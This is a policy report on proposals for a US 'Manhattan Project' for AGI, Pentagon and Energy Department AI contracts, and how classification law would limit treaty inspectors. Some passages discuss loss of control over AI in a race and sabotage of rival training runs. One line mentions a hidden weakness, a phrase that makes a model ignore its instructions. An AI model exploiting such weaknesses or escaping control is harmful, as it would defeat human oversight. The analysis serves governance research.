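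The recommendation gave no budget and did not say who would run the project, whether the labs would merge, or how much of the work would be secret. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan and Apollo projects were, but that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". According to Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, AI policy researchers noticed the proposal at once. That essay and The Washington Times (2024) quote an early wording in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the Commission's published summary now uses "surpass".

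The Commission offered little evidence of a race to AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter that contains the recommendation, says in its key findings that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and with its partners it had the advantage in advanced chips. The findings describe Chinese spending on AI for economic growth and for the military, but no Chinese program to build AGI. Within days of the report's release, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the Commission had not shown that China was racing to build AGI.

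Kuiken answered that the United States should not wait for evidence. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for warning. A few weeks before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Kuiken's reasoning is a fair argument for preparing, but a weaker one for openly declaring a race, because it would apply whatever China was doing and because the declaration might lead China to start racing.

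### How a DX rating works

The ratings come from regulations under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. Ordinary commercial orders are unrated. Orders for approved defense programs usually carry a DO rating, and a supplier must fill them before unrated orders if it cannot deliver both on time. DX orders take priority over DO and unrated orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few urgent programs, such as the mine-resistant trucks it rushed to Iraq in 2007.

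A company that receives a DX order has ten working days to accept or reject it. It can refuse on limited grounds, for example because it does not supply the product or because the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale.

Suppose a chip company can deliver 50,000 AI chips in March and 50,000 in April. It has promised 30,000 of the March chips to a cloud company and 20,000 to a Pentagon program with a DO rating. In January the AGI project places a DX order for 40,000 chips, to arrive in March. The deliveries then change as follows:

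| Customer | Rating | March before | March after | April after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project | DX | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Pentagon program | DO | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cloud company | none | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

The project pays for its chips like any other customer. The cloud company cannot recover damages from the chip company for the delay, because the Act protects suppliers that comply with a rated order. The chip company must also use the rating when it orders parts for these chips, so its American suppliers must move those orders up their queues. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has relied mainly on factories in Taiwan to make them, and the Act does not bind those factories. A DX rating could therefore give the project first claim on Nvidia's finished chips, but it would not make many more of them available.

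This part of the recommendation did not need Congress, since the Secretary of Defense could already assign DX ratings. In 2026 the administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic over the terms on which the company supplied its model, a much more contested use than giving chip orders priority.

A rating does not keep inspectors out, because it does not make anything secret or give the government control over the supplier's buildings. It may help inspectors by creating records of how many chips the project bought and when they arrived, although the government could classify those records.

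### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the defense authorization act for 2026, passed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and report back in early 2027. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not propose a unified AGI project either, but it told the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. The Energy Department compared its own science program, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project.

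The Commission's interest also shifted. In its 2025 annual report, it asked Congress for a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, which resembled the AGI proposal but concerned quantum computers. The report also examined how strength in one Chinese industry strengthens others. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper by one of the Commission's analysts, applied that idea to AI. Chinese companies mostly publish their model weights, charge low prices and try to get AI into as many factories and services as possible. The Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply human-level ability.

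The paper still describes the two countries as competing, but in a different contest from the race of 2024. In its figures for 2025, the largest American training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as the largest Chinese run, which used 1.5 × 10^25. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If the shortage is the reason, China might join a race to AGI once it had the chips, so the paper does not prove Kuiken wrong. It does make it harder to argue that China was racing toward a single finishing line.

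### How large the project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that a national project could manage by the end of 2027. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, and stressed that they were neither predicting nor recommending such a project. They assumed that the government would start the project, that it would combine private computing resources, and that its spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and NASA in the Apollo years peaked at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

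Three years of spending at the Apollo rate gives the following result for a training run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The 0.8 leaves a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware. The terms in brackets reflect an assumption that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. The chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, and the final 2 accounts for the speedup from less precise arithmetic.

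A check based on projected Nvidia sales in the United States suggests that the project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between this result and the earlier one. It is about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

Electricity did not look like the main obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The Act's original requisition authority lapsed in 1953, so officials would have to rely on priority ratings and a rarely used authority to allocate materials and facilities.

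The paper gives three reasons the estimate could be too high. A war over Taiwan might both trigger the project and cut off its chip supply. Such a large order would raise prices. Developers also usually run a series of smaller experiments before a training run of record size, which takes time that extra spending can only partly reduce.

Private spending has since overtaken the budget. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by Luong. After first-quarter earnings in 2026, Tom's Hardware put their plans for that year at about $725 billion. That is three times the Apollo figure, or about 2.4 percent of GDP by the same source's numbers. Some of the money pays for warehouses or buildings abroad, and many of the chips serve customers instead of training models. But a government that wanted to outspend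 the private sector on AI would now need a far larger program than Apollo.

A national project would mainly concentrate existing computing power. Berg and Ho calculate that putting existing resources under one organization would give the largest developer four to five times as much computing power, even without faster construction. That would bring progress forward by about a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data center at about 946 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the power Berg and Ho estimate the project would need. Much of the project's advantage would therefore come from chips that companies already used for other work, and merging them into a secret program could put them out of reach of inspectors who might otherwise have had access.

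### One secured project or several

The best argument for a single project is that private companies cannot protect what they are building. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. An anonymous security expert quoted in *Lock Down the Labs* thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash program on security, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability of theft below ten percent. Nobody outside the labs and the intelligence agencies can check either judgment.

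A single site would protect some secrets better than others. A company can keep model weights in one place and guard them. Methods are harder to protect, according to a RAND report, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Despite the Manhattan Project's guards, fences and censors, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

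Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effect on security unclear, because a single project would have fewer points of entry to guard but would be a more valuable target, and the government could help several companies improve their security without merging them. The effect on racing was also unclear, because American companies would stop racing each other but China might speed up in response. They tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, companies and the government can check one another, and customers can switch suppliers.

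Aschenbrenner thought the danger of concentrated power lay with the companies, and he did not want a chief executive to command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He trusted the courts, Congress and the armed forces, including generals who refuse illegal orders, to restrain a President as they do with nuclear weapons. But in *The Free World Must Prevail* he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could have perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police, and would not have to fear a coup. An American President with the same machines would not need the generals' consent either, so the traditional restraints would hold only if the project's designers built new ones into it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from this kind of problem. It considers a scenario of government control and identifies seven features that would reduce the risks.

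A single project has a safety advantage. Its managers could delay a training run for three months without worrying that an American competitor would overtake them, though they would still worry about China.

### Sabotage and trust

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would act against a Manhattan Project, which would be an obvious target. If both governments believe that superintelligence brings military dominance, neither can let the other finish first. Each can easily interfere, starting with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold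 War.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that this would deter anyone reliably. A government would struggle to know when a rival's program had become dangerous enough to attack, and might strike too early or too late. Aschenbrenner also expected sabotage and strong incentives to strike first. He proposed guarding the data centers and building up a lead. Hendrycks and his coauthors instead wanted each side to know more about the other's work, partly through AI-assisted inspections. They thought secrecy could make an American project less safe from attack.

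In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman agree with those who want to race to superintelligence that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. They say that a race would raise the risks of war between the great powers and of people losing control of the AI, and that even a victory could undermine liberal democracy by concentrating so much power in so few hands. They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it could be confident that the other was also holding back.

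Whether inspection can make restraint attractive depends on the payoffs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. An inspectorate could raise *p* above that threshold, and a secret project could push it below. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, and inspection alone cannot make restraint the better choice.

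Aschenbrenner in effect places a high value on winning the race to superintelligence, because the winner could set the terms for everyone else. Katzke and Futerman value winning less, because the winner might lose control of its own AI or provoke a war before finishing it. I think they have the better argument as long as nobody can show that a superintelligence would stay under control. But their conclusion depends on both governments sharing that doubt, since one confident government would be enough to start the race.

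### What a project would close to inspectors

Under the Commission's proposal, a lab could sign a multiyear contract, receive chips under a DX rating and keep working in its own buildings, with its commercial data centers as open as before. The contract's secrecy terms would determine how much of the lab's other work became secret. Congress would probably also have to debate and fund the program in public, which would make its existence hard to hide.

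Aschenbrenner's version of the project would put almost everything an inspector would want to see off limits. The government can classify information it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. This does not normally cover research a private company does for itself, but it would cover model weights and methods developed under the project's contracts. Researchers with clearances could not discuss them with a foreign inspector without the government's permission. If a treaty copied the national security exclusion in the US nuclear inspection agreement, officials could exclude the whole site from inspection because of its association with national security work. Under a law like the one implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the President could refuse the visit.

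Inspectors would find it hard to work even inside an AGI site. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, note that Los Alamos appeared on no map and that its scientists had cover stories. Their article for AI Frontiers suggests that an AGI site would need more security than most SCIFs (secure facilities for classified information), which have armed guards and zones where staff may not carry phones, cameras or fitness trackers. Inspectors would need special permission to bring in their own instruments, and without them would depend on what their hosts chose to show them.

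A project's existence would be harder to hide than its contents. A site that used more electricity than New York City would need power plants and transmission lines that satellites could photograph. The government could spread the work over several ordinary-looking data centers, though that would make training harder. The government would also have to explain where the researchers had gone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

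## Defense contracts with frontier AI labs

The US government has become a customer of nearly every frontier lab, though it has not started an AGI project. The first deployments on classified networks came in 2024, and by May 2026 eight technology companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's secret systems. How much of a lab a contract closes to inspectors depends on what the lab does for the government and where, and very little on the contract's price.

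### How the labs became suppliers

OpenAI's rules forbade customers to use its models for "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when the company dropped the phrase. In the changelog of its *Usage Policies* (2025), OpenAI described the revision only as making the rules clearer and adding guidance for particular services. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion two days after it happened. The ban on developing or using weapons stayed. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said that the company was already working with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, on tools to secure widely used software, and that it was unclear whether the old rule permitted such work.

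Anthropic moved onto classified networks in 2024. That June, it said it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models there, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. Whether it was first depends on the definition used, because Microsoft had told Bloomberg in May that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude would also run inside the software of Palantir, a data analysis company, on Amazon servers approved for secret work. By mid-2025, Anthropic was supplying Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for national security customers.

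In a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, President Biden told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, under rules that banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. He also made tracking foreign spying on American AI companies a top priority for US intelligence and told agencies to warn the companies about threats they found.

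On 4 November, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. On 4 December, OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, announced that they would work together on defenses against hostile drones, using Anduril's data to train AI models.

The US government cannot keep the original Llama model from inspectors because anyone can download its weights, although a contractor's military version could still be secret. A model trained on Anduril's data has no public copy, and inspecting it might reveal what American defenses fail to detect.

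### The $200 million awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made its first direct award to OpenAI on 16 June 2025. On 14 July it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, bringing the total to four, "each with a $200M ceiling". In the contract notices, the fourth recipient is AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company through which xAI presumably signed.

All four are prototype "other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements that fund research and prototypes without following all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. The two sides can negotiate who owns the resulting software and data instead of accepting the government's standard terms. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can usually award a production contract without a new competition, which is one reason a company might want a small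 agreement.

The public descriptions of the work are vague. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's task as developing prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) gave examples further from combat, including health care for military families, data on weapons purchases and cyber defense. CDAO wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Anthropic planned to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data, which means training an existing model further on that data. This is the most important detail in the announcements for an inspector, because fine-tuning produces a new set of weights.

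The Pentagon committed far less than the ceilings that made the headlines. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. According to the June notice and the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. The four awards together obligated just under $8 million of a possible $800 million.

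OpenAI's award had hardly grown nine months later. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, shows $2.0 million obligated as of 31 March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* records a less publicized agreement, under which US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. Public databases leave out some classified spending, so these figures are a minimum.

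Even the full ceilings would be small beside the labs' other revenue. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, so $200 million was 2 percent of one year's sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Harris and Cho. At that rate, the company takes in the $200 million ceiling in about a day and a half, and the $2 million the Pentagon actually obligated in about 22 minutes.

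A government lawyer would have trouble using these numbers to describe a whole lab as a defense plant. But a company that gives the Pentagon a model for free and installs it on a classified network has as much to keep secret about that installation as one that charges $200 million.

### The agreements of 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy centered on seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and included aggressive demands for access to data. Hegseth also told contracting officials to require that companies allow "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in late February the government moved to stop doing business with the company.

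Other labs took its place. xAI reached a deal for classified systems that month, and on 27 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that he said the deal reflected OpenAI's own bans on domestic mass surveillance and on using force without human responsibility. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud and that employees with security clearances would stay involved.

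On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists two types of network, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some companies had already signed contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not give prices or say when the models would be available.

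Congress did not get the terms either. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained on 6 July that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing except that it could deploy the technology on classified systems for all "lawful operational use". She requested the full text by 20 July and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the agreements. Foreign inspectors probably could not find out what a lab has promised the military if a senator cannot.

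Trump had meanwhile replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the directive orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The directive's wording is a little narrower, since it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

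Other parts of the directive matter more for inspection. By early September, officials were to issue a classified annex and draw up a plan for computing access that should include new high-security AI facilities. By early October, they were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships could include help with vetting staff and guarding data centers. The national security agencies were also to write standard methods, some classified, for testing AI. The new high-security facilities would be closed to outsiders from the start. The partnerships could also bring secrecy into commercial buildings where no military work is done, because a company's security plan might now contain warnings from American intelligence.

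By October 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks, and Anthropic was still not among them. On 25 September, a federal appeals court had allowed the Pentagon to keep removing the company's products from its systems.

### How a contract makes information secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. An authorized official can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans and weapons, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations that matter to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that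 disclosure could cause. Officials mark information secret if disclosure could cause serious damage, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

The first condition normally keeps a lab's privately funded research out of the system, however useful it would be to the military, though nuclear secrecy law works differently. Work for the government can meet the condition even if it is done in the company's own offices.

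Next, the agency writes a security specification, normally on a form called DD 254. The agency uses it to specify the highest level of classified information the company will need, whether the company may store any of it, and which guides list the facts that are secret. For a military language model, a guide might leave the model's name unclassified but mark its accuracy at identifying targets as secret. Company staff apply the guide themselves. If they write a report that draws on a secret fact, they have to mark the report secret too, and they don't need a new classification decision to do so.

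The form also bars contractors from releasing any information about the contract to the public without approval, even if it is unclassified. A standard clause in ordinary defense contracts goes further and bars them from giving unclassified contract information to almost anyone outside the company. Other transaction agreements need not contain that clause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the labs' agreements do because they are unpublished.

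The company also needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for one. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then investigates the company and its senior managers. Despite its name, the clearance covers the company as a legal entity, not its buildings. If the company needs to keep classified material on site, it sets aside particular rooms and computers, which the government approves. The Pentagon's cloud rules also require systems that handle secret data to run on separate hardware from systems that serve ordinary customers.

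Foreign investors complicate the clearance. Several labs have them, including OpenAI, which has taken money from SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The company has to report foreign ownership, debts and income, and the government may demand safeguards. If the foreign shareholding is small, the board may only have to promise to keep the investor away from classified work. A foreign majority owner may have to hand control to government-approved American directors. A company can also put its classified work in a subsidiary and formally bar the parent from access to classified information. OpenAI and Google signed their 2025 agreements through "Public Sector" subsidiaries, which would make this separation easier.

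Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, so the many foreign researchers at the labs cannot join the classified work. The same rule would keep out international inspectors unless the government chose to share classified information with a foreign state or an international body, which the President could do under a treaty. Secrecy law therefore allows the United States to admit inspectors to classified work, but it also makes refusal lawful and easy.

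Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If Congress had written a treaty's compute limits into American law, the order would forbid officials to classify a training run to hide that it exceeded those limits. But officials would be judging their own conduct, and American courts seldom overrule a decision to classify.

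### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to information that the government neither owns nor paid for. When someone applies for a patent, the patent office can show the application to defense agencies if publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the patent office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but willful disclosure is punishable by up to two years in prison.

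Around 6,000 such secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device he had developed without drawing on any secret government work. The government lifted the order within months, after public protests.

The Act applies only when someone files a patent application, so it doesn't cover training methods that a lab keeps as trade secrets, or model weights, which nobody patents. If a lab did apply to patent a way of training models with much less computing power, the government could forbid it to explain the method to an inspector. That would hamper an inspectorate that relied on compute limits, since a more efficient method lets a company build a more capable model below the same limit. Inspectors could still check the chips and electricity meters.

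### One model in three places

Suppose a lab uses its own money to train a model on 100,000 chips in a commercial data center for 100 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, as in earlier examples, the training takes about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The lab sells the model to the public. It also copies the weights to a classified network, where 2,000 separate chips fine-tune them on secret intelligence reports for five days. The fine-tuning takes about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the original training.

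A treaty inspector then asks to see everything connected with the model. The government's power to withhold it as classified would vary as follows:

| What the inspector asks for | Can the government classify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training logs at the commercial data center | No | The lab produced them for itself |
| Original weights | Probably not | The lab owns them |
| Version sold to the public | No | The lab owns it and customers already use it |
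| Servers on the classified network | Yes | They process secret data, and their capacity may itself be secret |
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes | The lab made them for the government from secret reports |
| Military users' questions and the model's answers | Yes | They contain secret information |
| The lab's own safety tests | No | The lab ran them for itself |
| Government tests using classified methods | Yes | The results could reveal the methods |

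The lab could still resist showing its weights and logs because they are business secrets, but that is an argument for managed access and does not involve national security. These answers apply only to secrecy law, and a broad treaty exclusion could cover more than that law does.

The "probably" beside the original weights reflects a gap in the law. An inspector who studied those weights might find a weakness, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions. The military version would probably share it, so the Pentagon would have good reason to want the original kept secret. Its lawyers might argue that the government controls the model because the June 2026 directive gives it the right to approve changes to systems the military uses. But the order on classification defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originated. The right to approve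 changes to the military's copy does not include that authority, and the lab, not the agency, originated the weights. The government would have a better case if it had paid for part of the original training or if the contract gave it ownership.

Lessons that engineers bring back from the secret network are harder to sort out. Anthropic's 2025 agreement included exchanging technical insights and performance data with the Pentagon. Cleared engineers working with secret reports might discover that the model misreads a certain kind of satellite image, then fix the fault in the next commercial version. The training data for that fix might reveal what the secret reports were about. In principle the engineers should ask for a security review before they bring anything back, but a cautious company might treat all records of the commercial fix as off limits, and an inspector could not tell whether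 that was justified.

A classified test result poses a similar problem. Suppose government testers find that the model can break into a certain type of power station control system. The finding may be secret even though the public version has the same ability. The inspector could not demand the result but might rediscover it by testing the public version.

The separate servers are the largest certain loss for an inspector. The five days of fine-tuning hardly matter for a compute limit, but the inspector has only the government's word that the chips did nothing else, and even 2,000 chips could pass the EU AI Act's compute threshold in a full year. An inspector could still ask the chip manufacturer how many it had delivered, because an ordinary sales record does not become secret just because the buyer does secret work. But officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together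 they reveal something that none of them reveals alone, so they might refuse to release a complete list of the chips in the Pentagon's AI sites even if an inspector could lawfully obtain every delivery record separately.

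## The Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy also puts commercial AI models on secret networks. Three of its 17 national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design the country's nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department. The rest mostly do open research. Since November 2025 the department has been linking all 17 through one AI program, the Genesis Mission, which the main frontier AI labs have agreed to support.

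### The executive order

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", from which the department and its laboratories descend. *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), which the White House published the same day, compares the mission to the Apollo program instead.

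The order requires the department to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform combines the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific data, simulation software, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that carry out research tasks, and robotic laboratories. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a model might propose a compound, an agent would plan the tests, a supercomputer would simulate them, and a robotic laboratory would make the compound and measure it. The measurements would then become training data.

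Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the program. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

The order counts its deadlines from the day of signing:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
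| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing available from the government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and manufacturing |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the President, then every year |

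The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the list had grown to 33 by the summer and that one of the new challenges was to design weapons components faster with AI agents.

### What the order says about security

Section 3(b) requires the Secretary to run the platform under security rules "consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including the existing rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. It creates no new category of secrets, but it lists economic competition beside national security as a reason for protection. In an inspection, a business secret usually justifies covering a screen, while a national security secret may justify keeping inspectors out of the building. An official who relied on section 3(b) could cite both reasons without distinguishing between them.

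The supply-chain rules govern which equipment and software may go into a federal system, so they could make it harder for inspectors to attach a foreign-made monitoring device to the chips.

Section 5(c) covers outside partners such as companies and universities. The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, settle who owns inventions, and protect trade secrets. Partners must comply with classification, privacy and export-control law, and the department must apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to everyone who uses the platform. The order sets no deadline for any of this. In slides from late March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) said that a group of experts was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting.

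Of these duties, export control would probably obstruct inspectors most. Under US law, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China and may need a license. The same rule would apply to foreign inspectors unless Congress made an exception. The rules are stricter at the nuclear weapons laboratories, where the defense authorization act for 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas unless the Secretary of Energy grants a waiver.

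Section 5(d), a single sentence on other countries, directs Kratsios to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". In June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner, in an arrangement the Department of Energy valued at $1 billion. Gil had said in El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026) that "America First" did not mean America alone. Japanese scientists on a shared project may well see more of a laboratory than an inspector would, but the United States chooses what to show them and can end their access at any time.

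### The first year

The department opened a $293 million competition in March 2026 and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest award is $60 million over three years for Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. The project aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

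Twelve larger awards, worth $159 million in total, followed in October. Most of the examples in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) are civilian science, such as a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and calculations in particle physics. By then the portfolio had reached 297 projects at 369 institutions.

Other agencies have joined. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), issued on the mission's first anniversary, counts 20. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts the number at around 15, with commitments of more than $5 billion. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, so much of the growth may come from the military.

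Companies and nonprofits take part through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from 41 outside members in July to about 70 in November. Over the same period, their contributions rose from $800 million to $2.5 billion. Much of this is computing, model access and tokens (the units of text AI companies bill by), so the total depends on how the companies price their own products.

Congress has offered less money for the Genesis Mission than the administration wanted. The order committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. The department started with funds it already had, including $320 million in awards in December 2025. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, while proposing to cut the department's Office of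 Science by 13 percent, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft published in November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices.

That draft was not law in early December. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the 12 spending bills for 2027 had passed by 30 November. The department was funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was already preparing for another stopgap to 31 March. That would leave the decision to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

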